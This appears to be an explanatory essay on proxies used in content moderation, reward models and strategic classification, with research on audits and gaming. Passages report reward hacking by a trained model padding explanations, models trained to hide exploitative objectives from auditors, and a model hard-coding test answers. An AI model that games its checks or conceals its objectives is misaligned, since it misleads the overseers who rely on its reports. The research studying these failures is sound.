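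The researchers also asked two open models, Gemma and Qwen, to cite the parts of the policy that supported their decisions. They divided Bluesky's policy into 177 rules, 40% of which neither model ever cited. When the models disagreed about whether a post was rude, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen cited the exceptions. A post's author who saw only one of these reasons could find it convincing.

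OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can contain invented material, including policy language that differs from the policy it received. A moderator therefore has to check the model's stated reason against the comment and the policy before relying on it. The stated reason still gives the commenter something specific to dispute. Someone told "this insults another person" can reply that the comment was about themselves, whereas a score of 0.70 is harder to dispute in this way.

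Running Gemini on the 4,000 posts cost between $26 and $49, depending on how much of the policy it was given. At the higher price, processing the 1.14 billion posts that the researchers collected from Bluesky between March and December 2025 would cost about $14 million. With the full policy, Gemma processed about 49 posts with images per minute, so keeping up with Bluesky would take roughly 50 copies running at once. Other platforms have longer policies. Meta's has about 26,000 words, compared with about 3,000 in Bluesky's.

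OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its policy-reading model examines, which reduces the cost of running the model. If the classifiers pass on 80% of the harmful material, and the slower model recognizes 90% of that, the system catches 72% overall. However careful the policy is, the model can't catch the 20% that the classifiers missed. People who read the policy might not realize that another proxy first selects the material it is applied to.

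Smaller models are narrowing the gap in cost. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier 23 to 90 times smaller than the models it was compared with, with an F1 on users' prompts within 1.7 points of the best. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a 3-billion-parameter model that takes a written question, such as "Does this comment insult another person?", and returns a score. Its developers report an F1 of 91.3% on a test of detailed policies. Moderators can rewrite the question as easily as a policy, but a comment's author would again get only a score.

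### Letting moderators choose when to trust a classifier

Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, combined keywords with a classifier. People choose keywords that identify comments on which they trust the classifier, and the system reports a comment only if it contains one of those keywords and the classifier labels it toxic. Requiring both raises precision, whereas Huang and colleagues added a model grader to a math checker to raise recall.

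The forum could choose the word "you" and a classifier threshold of 0.35. Both insults contain "you" and score above the threshold, so the system reports them. The lost-keys comment scores 0.70 but doesn't contain "you", so it stays up. The rule would fail on other comments, such as an insult that uses "him" instead of "you", but it separates these three, which neither the keyword "idiot" nor any threshold could do alone. In the study, "you" was one of the most useful words on Wikipedia comments, because the classifier was good at telling which comments containing it were attacks.

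Researchers recruited 240 crowdworkers and asked each to choose at least ten words. Some chose words to combine with a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, and others wrote plain keyword rules like AutoModerator's. On other Wikipedia comments, combining the words with the classifier was more precise than using either the classifier or the keyword rules alone. On Reddit comments, the combination was still more precise than the classifier, but not more precise than the keyword rules. The classifier was poorly suited to Reddit, where only 58% of the comments it flagged were toxic even with a threshold of 0.93.

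Showing people the words that most influenced the classifier helped them write rules faster, but it can also lead them to copy the classifier's mistakes. On Reddit, the resulting sets of rules were less precise than plain keyword rules. The displayed words included a common swear word that Reddit users often write in harmless comments, and many participants chose it.

*Rule By Example* (Clarke, Hall and colleagues, 2023) used 2,957 words and phrases as rules in training, each paired with an example of a hateful text containing it. Two neural networks learned to place hateful texts close to the examples for matching rules, and harmless texts farther away. The table gives F1 scores on three datasets.

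| Dataset | Word list alone | Trained classifier | Rule By Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts (HateXplain) | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Wikipedia comments (Jigsaw) | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Reddit entries (Contextual Abuse Dataset) | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The classifier performed much better than the word list. Combining the two gave a small further gain, but the evidence for that gain is weaker. On Wikipedia comments, where hate is rare, only 16% of the comments the list flagged were hateful, and it found 36% of all the hateful comments.

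After flagging a text, Rule By Example looks up any rules the text matches and the examples most similar to it. A moderator could therefore show an author a readable rule. But if a text matches no rule, as with a misspelled slur, the system decides by comparing it with randomly chosen examples. It searches for the most similar example only afterward, so the rule it displays may be relevant but isn't necessarily what caused the flag.

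### Explanations and appeals

Reddit is now moving from keywords to written policies. Its Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post violates the intent of a community's rule. According to The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), Reddit tested it in over 700 communities and plans to eventually replace AutoModerator's enforcement features with it and related tools. Reddit has promised not to change existing enforcement until it has tested the replacements with moderators. In *Reddit mods*, the newsletter writer Scott relays a complaint that Rules Hub could enforce only two of eight rules.

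*Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Android Authority, 2026) explains that moderators choose whether Rules Hub removes a post or sends it for review. Reddit says in a statement quoted by Social Media Today that moderators can also preview a rule before enabling it and review logs afterward. If someone reads the logs, these features address two of the problems that moderators had described to Song and colleagues.

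Authors may still learn little about why their posts were removed. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes a Reddit feature that warns people before they post a link that breaks a community's rules, and another that suggests removal reasons to moderators. But Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* describes a test of automatic removal notices that give no reason and don't cover AutoModerator's removals. Explanations may improve later behavior. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019) quotes a study of 32 million Reddit posts in which Jhaver concluded that educating users can work better than punishing them. The study found an association between explanations and users' later behavior, but moderators may have given more explanations to people who were already likely to improve.

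In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give authors reasons for a removal and to disclose any use of automation in the decision. Large platforms must also let authors complain, and they can't use software alone to decide complaints. Their transparency reports must include indicators of accuracy and possible error rates for automated moderation.

Appeal figures are a poor substitute for those error rates. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them by mistake. If 5% of the wronged authors appeal and all of them win, the platform reverses 50 removals, or 0.5%, although 10% were mistakes. If clearer explanations lead 20% to appeal, reversals rise to 2% with no change in accuracy. Neither figure includes the misspelled insults that stayed up, because their authors have no reason to appeal. To estimate both kinds of error, a platform needs people to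 judge random samples of the comments it removed and the comments it kept.

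## What an audit can find before a proxy is used

A platform can sample its mistaken removals only after it has started removing comments. To find faults earlier, auditors can read a proxy's rules, test the proxy on chosen cases, or examine the internal calculations of a learned model.

Auditors can read any proxy that people have written down, such as a formula, a rubric or X's published code. They can learn how it combines its inputs and what it leaves out, but not which inputs it will receive or how closely the result matches the target. Facebook's rule for halving the scores of harmful posts, for example, didn't show how high some scores were. Google's debugging tool helps because it shows the actual inputs next to the scores.

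Auditors can test any proxy, readable or not, on cases whose right answers they already know, as HateCheck does for hate speech classifiers. The results hold only for similar cases. If a checker makes no mistakes on 300 answers drawn at random, its error rate could still be 1%, since a checker with that error rate would pass the test about 5% of the time. Training can also make a rare error common, as in the earlier example of the trigger phrase. Cases chosen to test for a particular fault expose it much faster than random ones, but auditors can choose them only for faults they already suspect. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, the trained model exploited its checker less often when the audited answers included more of the possible exploits.

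A neural network converts each answer into long lists of numbers, called activations, before scoring it. Auditors can look for a pattern in the activations that correlates with a feature of the answer, such as its length, then remove the pattern and see whether the score changes. This can show that the model relies on that feature, but not that the auditors have found every feature it relies on. People also have to decide whether the feature is a fair sign of quality.

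### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks audits of opaque models are a poor substitute for models people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts and hospitals should use readable models instead of opaque ones with explanations. Such an explanation is usually a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. The imitation can't be perfect, because then the simpler model could replace the opaque one. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which.

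An explanation can also reproduce a model's scores while misdescribing how the model computes them. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because its scores could depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

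Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. The claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and past arrests. Rudin's main example is a list of three rules that predicts arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses
- anyone with more than three prior offenses

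On data from Broward County, Florida, this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by minimizing:

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Short lists are also less prone to clerical mistakes. If clerks enter 1% of items wrongly, 73% of forms with 130 items contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three items.

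In this example, a fitting procedure produced the readable model. Experts designed the opaque one, COMPAS, by hand, and Rudin thinks people could interpret it if its owner published it. Secrecy can therefore make a hand-built proxy as hard to read as a neural network.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin wrote with colleagues, extends the claim to images. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug research tasks in which opaque models were slightly more accurate than readable ones. It also describes a study of policy decisions that found no direct tradeoff, but also found that readable models were not inherently easier for people to explain. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) analyzes how each of these relationships can arise.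 Restricting a model to a readable form reduces accuracy if the restriction excludes the best rule, but it can help when data are scarce because a simpler model fits less of the noise.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) answers Rudin more directly. Its opaque model had an AUC of 0.917 and its readable model 0.900. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so the opaque model ordered about 17 more of every 1,000 such pairs correctly. A predictor built from the opaque model's explanations came close to the model itself, so the explanations had kept most of the useful information. This doesn't answer the objection about COMPAS, because a predictor can closely match a model's scores while using the wrong features.

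Reward models and moderation classifiers work on raw text, where Rudin's claim is weaker. Sharma and colleagues' readable regression predicted human preferences nearly as well as an opaque model, but only after GPT-4 had turned the text into meaningful features. In moderation, plain word lists did much worse than trained classifiers.

### Whether people notice a readable model's mistakes

Readable models help only if people use what they read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. Within each group, some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same predictions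 for nearly all the apartments, so the experiments could isolate the effect of presentation.

Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 above the same apartment with one bathroom. The researchers invented the three-bathroom apartment to see whether people would correct the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. They followed that output no more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature model, although following it would have improved their own estimates. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the coefficients corrected the inflated price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US median, gave the same result.

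In the third experiment, 1,000 people made their own estimates before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned. The researchers suggest that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment.

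The experiments measured how far people moved from the model's price, which is only indirect evidence of whether they noticed the mistake. The participants were also laypeople doing one simple task, and specialists might do better.

Readability did help the researchers, who saw the large coefficient, realized the model would overprice extra bathrooms, and designed their test apartment accordingly. They note that this would have been harder with an opaque model. Auditors searching for a fault are much like the researchers, while moderators who review one flagged comment after another are more like the participants. Showing moderators a detailed breakdown of every score could therefore make them less likely to notice an odd case.

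### An audit with exact answers

It is usually hard to tell how well an audit worked, because nobody can measure the target exactly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where the target can be measured exactly. A written policy decides whether an AI agent may use a tool, based on ten features such as the user's role and where the data would go. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to compute the decision for each one. A language model has to explain one of the policy's decisions in a few sentences.

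The program, called an oracle, finds every smallest set of features that determines the decision regardless of the other features. True quality is the F1 score of the features the explanation cites, minus penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. In one case the model cited eight features, including the three that mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its score was 0.55.

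The researchers compared this exact score with simpler checks that a developer might use. An outcome-only check rewards the right decision regardless of the reasons. A sufficiency check holds the cited features fixed and measures how often the decision stays the same as the others vary. Before training, they audited each check by calculating its selection error, the share of pairs in which it scores the worse explanation higher, with ties counting as half. All the scores below are invented except the 0.55.

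| Explanation | True quality | Outcome-only check | Sufficiency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the three features that matter | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Cites two of the three | 0.80 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Cites all three and five irrelevant ones | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| Cites only irrelevant features | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The outcome-only check ties on all six pairs, so its selection error is 0.5, the same as guessing. The sufficiency check ties on one pair and gets another wrong, because it scores the padded explanation higher than the one that cites two features. Its selection error is 1.5/6 = 0.25. In the real audit, the outcome-only check had a selection error of 0.504 and the sufficiency check 0.208.

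The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, for 150 steps with each check as the reward. Before training, the model's true quality was 0.731 on 96 cases from policies not used in training. The selection errors in this table come from a separate audit on the training policies, so they differ slightly from the figures above. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

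| Reward | Selection error | Scores too high or too low on average | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | Neither | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Sufficiency check | 0.209 | Too high | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Outcome-only check | 0.453 | Too high | 0.714 |
| Exact score with random errors in 15% of features | 0.192 | Too low | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Model grader | 0.090 | Too low | 0.865 |
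| Check based on a policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | Too low | 0.875 and 0.840 |

In the first run with the sufficiency check, the check's score reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to cite more features, whether or not they mattered. Its explanations did not get longer, so a developer watching only length would have missed the padding.

The outcome-only check soon gave every explanation in a group the same score, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Random errors weakened the signal without encouraging padding, but they did nearly as much damage as the sufficiency check.

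The model grader did no measurable harm. The researchers had informally expected the model to exploit it because it scored explanations too generously at the start of training, but the grader's low selection error correctly suggested that it would do no harm. This was a single run, and the grader only identified which features an explanation cited, while a program calculated the score.

The researchers predicted the kind of failure from the selection error, whether a check scored too high or too low, and how often all the explanations in a group got the same reward in a short trial run. They ran the audit on the training policies only after the original runs, so the replications are a fairer test of the predictions.

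The researchers repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times with different software, varying the model and settings. The check reduced true quality in all ten runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The model padded its citations every time. But true quality ended only 0.017 to 0.096 below that of models trained on the exact score, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. They tested several explanations for the smaller gap, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, and none accounted for it.

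No model in these experiments had more than about 4 billion parameters, and explaining access policies is a narrow task. The audit gave similar results on 14 real policies, but the task was too easy for any damage from training to show clearly.

For most reward models, auditors have no oracle and must rely on people's labels. Without ties, selection error is the share of labeled pairs that the reward model gets wrong. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov found that accuracy on such pairs poorly predicted how reliable a judge would remain during training. The choice of test answers may partly explain why their result differs from that of Arunkumar and colleagues, who deliberately included padded explanations of the kind that training later produced.

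### Searching for biases in reward models

Researchers knew what to test because they could see the large coefficient for bathrooms. A neural reward model has no coefficients that can be read this way, so auditors need other ways to find likely faults.

One way to audit a proxy before using it is to test it on every answer of a certain kind. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian (2025) had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models trained for similar purposes gave substantially different scores. The scores also showed biases toward certain identity groups, which may be a side effect of training models to be harmless.

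*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traced some differences between reward models to the language models they were built on. A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. Across the ten reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The underlying language models showed the same difference before any preference training.

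An auditor could read every human choice in the training data and still miss this bias. But reward models usually score much longer answers, so the one-word answers don't show how large the effect would be in ordinary use.

Programs can also search the preference data for suspicious patterns. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that looks for surface features that distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. The patterns it found included length and apologetic refusals, which no one had specified in advance. In one of six categories, none of its 95 candidate features was significant. The search couldn't show whether the data had no such pattern or had one the program couldn't describe.

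To examine how reward models represent length, Fein and colleagues compared the activations for long and short correct answers to the same questions:

length direction = average activations for long answers − average activations for short answers

They scaled this direction to have length 1, then removed the part of each answer's activations that lay along it. For example, if the activations were (3, 4) and the direction were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4). In an older reward model, this cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 on a broad set of answers. Average accuracy across five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Removing the direction changed the older model's scores, so those scores must have depended on it.

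Fein and colleagues also found that reward models favored or penalized the writing styles of particular language models. They class this bias, like agreement with the user, as too entangled with other information to fix by removing a single direction.

Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature has one clear meaning. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a similar network to find which superficial attributes affect a reward model's scores, then edits only the final layer, which turns activations into a score. Averaged over five reward models, this improved results on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so developers can trace each score to a few features.

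*RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a separate model to explain a reward model, based on how its scores change when parts of an answer change. Developers can use the explanations to identify possible biases and create training data to correct them. Rudin's objection applies because a plausible explanation may not describe what the reward model computes. Auditors can still test for any bias it suggests.

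Retraining may only partly correct a bias that an audit finds. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs of answers, with the answer that had more jargon, vagueness or another known fault labeled as worse. The models' disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

### Blind audits of trained models

If an audit of the proxy misses a fault, developers can still look for its effects in the trained model before releasing it. To test whether people could do this, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that objective, then had four teams investigate the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective.

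Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a bias against regulating AI, and trained them not to confess. The agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

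Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, which had another model write many varied opening texts for the audited model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that examined activations helped less. On models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, they raised success from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they did slightly worse than chat alone. Researchers had deliberately added these behaviors with narrow training, so faults that arise during ordinary training may be harder to find.

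Agents also failed to use good evidence. When given impossible programming problems, one audited model hard-coded the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the agents usually asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for hard-coded answers.

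## Whether publishing a rule helps people game it

Publishing a proxy lets outsiders audit it, but it also shows the people it is used to judge what to change. Companies often give this risk of gaming as their reason for secrecy. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) mentions Google's ranking algorithm and the US company FICO's credit-scoring formula as examples.

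Whether a proxy's owner can read it is a separate matter from whether the people it judges know how it scores them.

| | People judged know how it scores | People judged don't know |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner can read it** | X's published weights | Google's curves and thresholds |
| **Owner can't read it** | A neural ranking model that anyone can download and run | A company's private reward model |

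People and models can also learn about a proxy without being shown it. European politicians didn't know Facebook's weights but could see which posts did well, and a language model in training can find a checker's loopholes without reading its code. Someone who can submit test applications can find a pass mark anywhere from 1 to 100 in at most seven tries by halving the range each time, even if they learn only whether each one passes.

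People can also game opaque models by probing them. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report about a lender that used phone data to approve loans. A swindler used 30 SIM cards to study the lender's approvals for several months, worked out its algorithms, and took $30,000 in one day.

### When gaming is worth the cost

In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues model gaming as a game with two moves. First, someone publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person then changes their features only if the benefit of being accepted outweighs the effort or expense of the change. In their opening example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If it admits children based on the number of books at home, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

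Suppose the school scores each home's books, and only children from homes that naturally score 10 or more do well. A place is worth 3 to every family, and each extra point costs 1. If the school publishes a pass mark of 10, every family that naturally scores 7 or more will buy any books it needs to pass, assuming that a family at exactly 7 buys them even though it only breaks even. The school can correct for this by raising the mark to 13, so that only families that naturally score 10 or more will pass.

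| Natural score | Should the school admit? | Pass mark of 10 | Pass mark of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | No | Rejected | Rejected |
| 8 | No | Spends 2 and passes | Rejected |
| 10 | Yes | Passes | Spends 3 and passes |
| 12 | Yes | Passes | Spends 1 and passes |
| 14 | Yes | Passes | Passes |

The school now admits the right children again, but families from 10 to 13 have to buy useless books for a place they would otherwise have got without buying any. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work by Milli and colleagues on this "social burden".

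Raising the mark does more harm when points cost some families more than others. If poorer families find each point twice as hard to afford, they can add only 1.5 points before the cost exceeds the value of the place. With a mark of 13, the school rejects poorer families who start between 10 and 11.5, even though their children would do well. No single mark is right for both groups, because lowering it to 11.5 would let those families in but would also admit richer families who start at 8.5 or above.

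Raising the mark can also be a mistake when people raise their scores by actually improving. Suppose the score measures reading skill, and tutoring improves that skill at the same cost. With a mark of 10, a child at 8 gets two points' worth of tutoring and becomes a good candidate. With a mark of 13, the child would need five points' worth, which costs more than the place is worth, so the family doesn't buy any tutoring and the school loses a pupil who would have done well.

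Finding the best rule is easy with one score and one price. Hardt and colleagues also found an efficient method for many features, provided that the price of each combination of features doesn't depend on where a person started. They proved that without this restriction on prices, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a standard assumption, no fast algorithm can always find even a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve.

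### What secrecy can and can't do

If no family knew that books counted, none would buy extra ones, and the school could keep its mark at 10 without making mistakes or imposing costs on anyone. Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, measure what a designer gives up by publishing:

price of transparency = designer's cost with the rule published ÷ designer's cost with the rule hidden

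If a lender's bad decisions cost it $100,000 a year with a hidden rule and $150,000 with a published one, the price is 1.5.

This comparison assumes that a hidden rule stays hidden. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can learn from outcomes. The OpenSCHUFA project collected data from volunteers to try to reverse-engineer Germany's secret credit score.

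Ghalme and colleagues modeled people who estimate an unpublished rule from what happened to others. The rule's owner has already allowed for gaming, as the school does with its mark of 13.

Suppose the natural scores are spread evenly from 0 to 20, and families conclude from their friends' results that the mark is 12. They are wrong only about scores between 12 and 13, which cover 5% of families. But every family from 9 to 12 now buys just enough books to reach 12, and those between 12 and 13 buy none. The school rejects them all, including every family from 10 to 13 that it wanted to admit, or 15% of the population. It would have made no mistakes if it had published the mark. Ghalme and colleagues call the difference the price of opacity:

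price of opacity = error rate with the rule hidden − error rate with the rule published

Here it is 15 percentage points. It would have been 5 if families had guessed 14, because only those between 10 and 11 would have wrongly given up. A small misunderstanding can affect many people because those who game a rule all stop just past where they think the cutoff is.

Experiments on loan requests showed that secrecy can add many errors in practice, and that it can harm people with few social connections most. In some cases, though, people's mistaken beliefs about the rule happen to reduce errors. The result also concerns rules that already take gaming into account, so it doesn't show that a school would gain by publishing a mark of 10 that nobody suspects.

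Wang and colleagues argue that publishing a rule can help a company even when people game it. In their model, a company hires workers of high or low talent. The company looks at one feature that makes workers more productive, such as training, and one that only correlates with talent, such as a preference for a certain text editor. Training is easier for talented workers. Anyone can easily claim to use the editor, but workers don't know that it counts while the rule is secret.

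Once the company publishes the rule, everyone claims to use the editor, so the claim no longer helps identify talented workers. Talented workers then have to train more to stand out. If training is much easier for them than for other workers, only they do it, and the company can tell the two groups apart. If it is only slightly easier, both groups train and the company hires both, which can still benefit the company if training raises productivity enough. The company may gain more from publishing when using the editor was a good predictor of talent, because talented workers had been relying on it instead of training.

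In most cases where the company prefers to publish its rule, the workers would be better off if it stayed secret, because they pay for the extra training. The argument also applies only when people can improve a feature in a useful way. An employer may have such a feature, but a spam filter doesn't, because senders can't make an unwanted advertisement welcome by working harder on it.

### A field experiment in Kenya

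Björkegren and colleagues tested hidden and published rules with real payments. Working with the Busara Center, a research organization in Nairobi, they gave 1,557 people a smartphone app that recorded more than 1,000 features of how they used their phones. Lenders in Kenya use similar data to decide whom to lend to, and 27% of adults there had such a loan outstanding at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app instead paid people based on a characteristic, such as income, that it predicted from their phone use.

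The experiment had three kinds of week:

1. In control weeks, everyone who uploaded data got the same payment, so the app recorded ordinary behavior.
2. In simple weeks, the app paid for one behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This showed how easily people could change it. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people called during working hours.
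3. In complex weeks, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Some saw only this offer. Others also saw the formula and a calculator for trying out different behavior.

Under a published formula, the app might pay 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. It paid at least 50 shillings, even if the formula gave less.

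The researchers assumed that the cost of changing a behavior rises with the square of the change. A person who knows the formula then does best with:

change in behavior = payment per action ÷ cost parameter

They used their estimates of these costs to build a second rule for each characteristic, one that allowed for gaming. The two rules for income were as follows, with payments in US cents:

| Behavior | Cost parameter | Standard rule | Gaming-resistant rule |
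|---|---|---|---|
| Each call made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Each text sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each text received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Each evening text | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |

By this formula, the standard rule should lead a typical person to send about 11 fewer texts a week, and the resistant rule about 3 fewer. The resistant rule hardly changes the payment for calls, which are harder to fake.

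If everyone had cut their texts by the same number, the researchers could have corrected for this by adjusting the constant in the formula, as the school raised its mark. But people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behavior as those at the 10th, so a low text count could mean either a high income or skill at gaming the formula.

The next table covers all the characteristics together. The error is the typical gap between what the app paid and what it would have paid if it had known the person's real characteristic.

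| | Standard rule | Gaming-resistant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Published | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. If a company had switched to the resistant rule when it published its rule, its error would have been only 9.3% higher than with the standard rule kept hidden. The difference in error between the two published rules was statistically significant for all characteristics together, but not for income alone.

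People who saw only the offer guessed poorly at what the app rewarded. Their behavior moved in the rewarded direction in 38.5% of the estimates, compared with 75.4% for people who saw the formula. Secrecy therefore worked well here, but under unusually favorable conditions. People had only a few weeks to learn, while the swindler with 30 SIM cards had months, and the researchers never gave the hidden version of a challenge to anyone who had already seen the formula for the same characteristic.

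Other features of the design may have exaggerated the harm from publishing the standard rules. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) favored characteristics for which the two rules differed noticeably, which tends to select rules that are sensitive to gaming (*Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, online appendix). Phone use was also a weak proxy, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income.

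Before publishing a rule, a company could use this method to estimate how much performance the rule would lose. The researchers' model, using data from the control and simple weeks, predicted a 9.8% loss from publishing the resistant rules, close to the actual 9.3%. It was much less accurate for the standard rules, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64.

### What spammers learned without seeing the filter

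Spammers have gamed learned filters for decades, usually without seeing them. A simple learned filter gives each word a weight based on how often it appears in spam and in ordinary mail. Suppose "pills" has a weight of 3, "free" has a weight of 2, and the filter blocks any message that totals 4 or more. A message containing both words scores 5 and is blocked. If the spammer adds three words common in ordinary mail, each with a weight of −0.5, the total falls to 3.5 and the message gets through. The filter's owner can read the whole list of weights, but the spammer can find such words without it by sending test messages to their own account.

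In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi and colleagues modeled spam filtering as a contest in which the spammer looks for the easiest change that gets a message through and the filter's designer tries to anticipate it. In 2005, Lowd and Meek studied how a spammer could find an easy way past an unseen filter by sending test messages, and how many messages that would take.

Operators usually respond by retraining the filter on the new spam, which starts another round. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, simulated such rounds in a case chosen to show how badly this can go. A standard rule had a squared error of 0.27 on ordinary behavior and 3,961 once people gamed it. Retraining cut the error to 626, then 8.4, and after 1,000 rounds to 1.96. A rule that anticipated the gaming reached 1.94 immediately, but it needed accurate estimates of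 how hard gaming is. With poor estimates its error was 10.8, still far below the standard rule's 3,961.

Hardt and colleagues tested their own method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the researchers' estimates of how hard it is for spammers to change their reviews were wrong. The method can exploit the fact that some changes defeat the spammer's purpose. For example, a spammer who wants people to click a link to malware can reword the message freely but can't drop the link, so an operator could announce that it blocks such links and lose little.

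### Community Notes

Google's measure of distance from trusted sites also depends on something that is hard to fake, as does the way Community Notes uses ratings. Community Notes lets users of X attach corrections to misleading posts, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. X publishes the scoring rule, so anyone who wants to promote or bury a note can study it.

The rule requires agreement between people who usually disagree. At its core is this formula:

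predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A program uses matrix factorization to fit all these numbers to people's ratings. It estimates viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without being given a definition of a viewpoint. A note appears only if its helpfulness number is high enough, and support that the viewpoints can explain doesn't count toward that number.

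In a simplified example, a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and the overall average is 0.5. Raters have viewpoints of +1 or −1, and all are equally lenient.

| Note | Helpful ratings from the +1 side | Helpful ratings from the −1 side | Overall approval | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Same note after a campaign | 950 of 950 | 0 of 50 | 95% | 0.5 | 0 |
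| Note with broad support | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80% | 0 | 0.3 |

The campaign adds 900 votes, enough to win any ordinary poll, but it doesn't change the note's helpfulness score. Knowing the formula doesn't help people who can only add votes from their own side.

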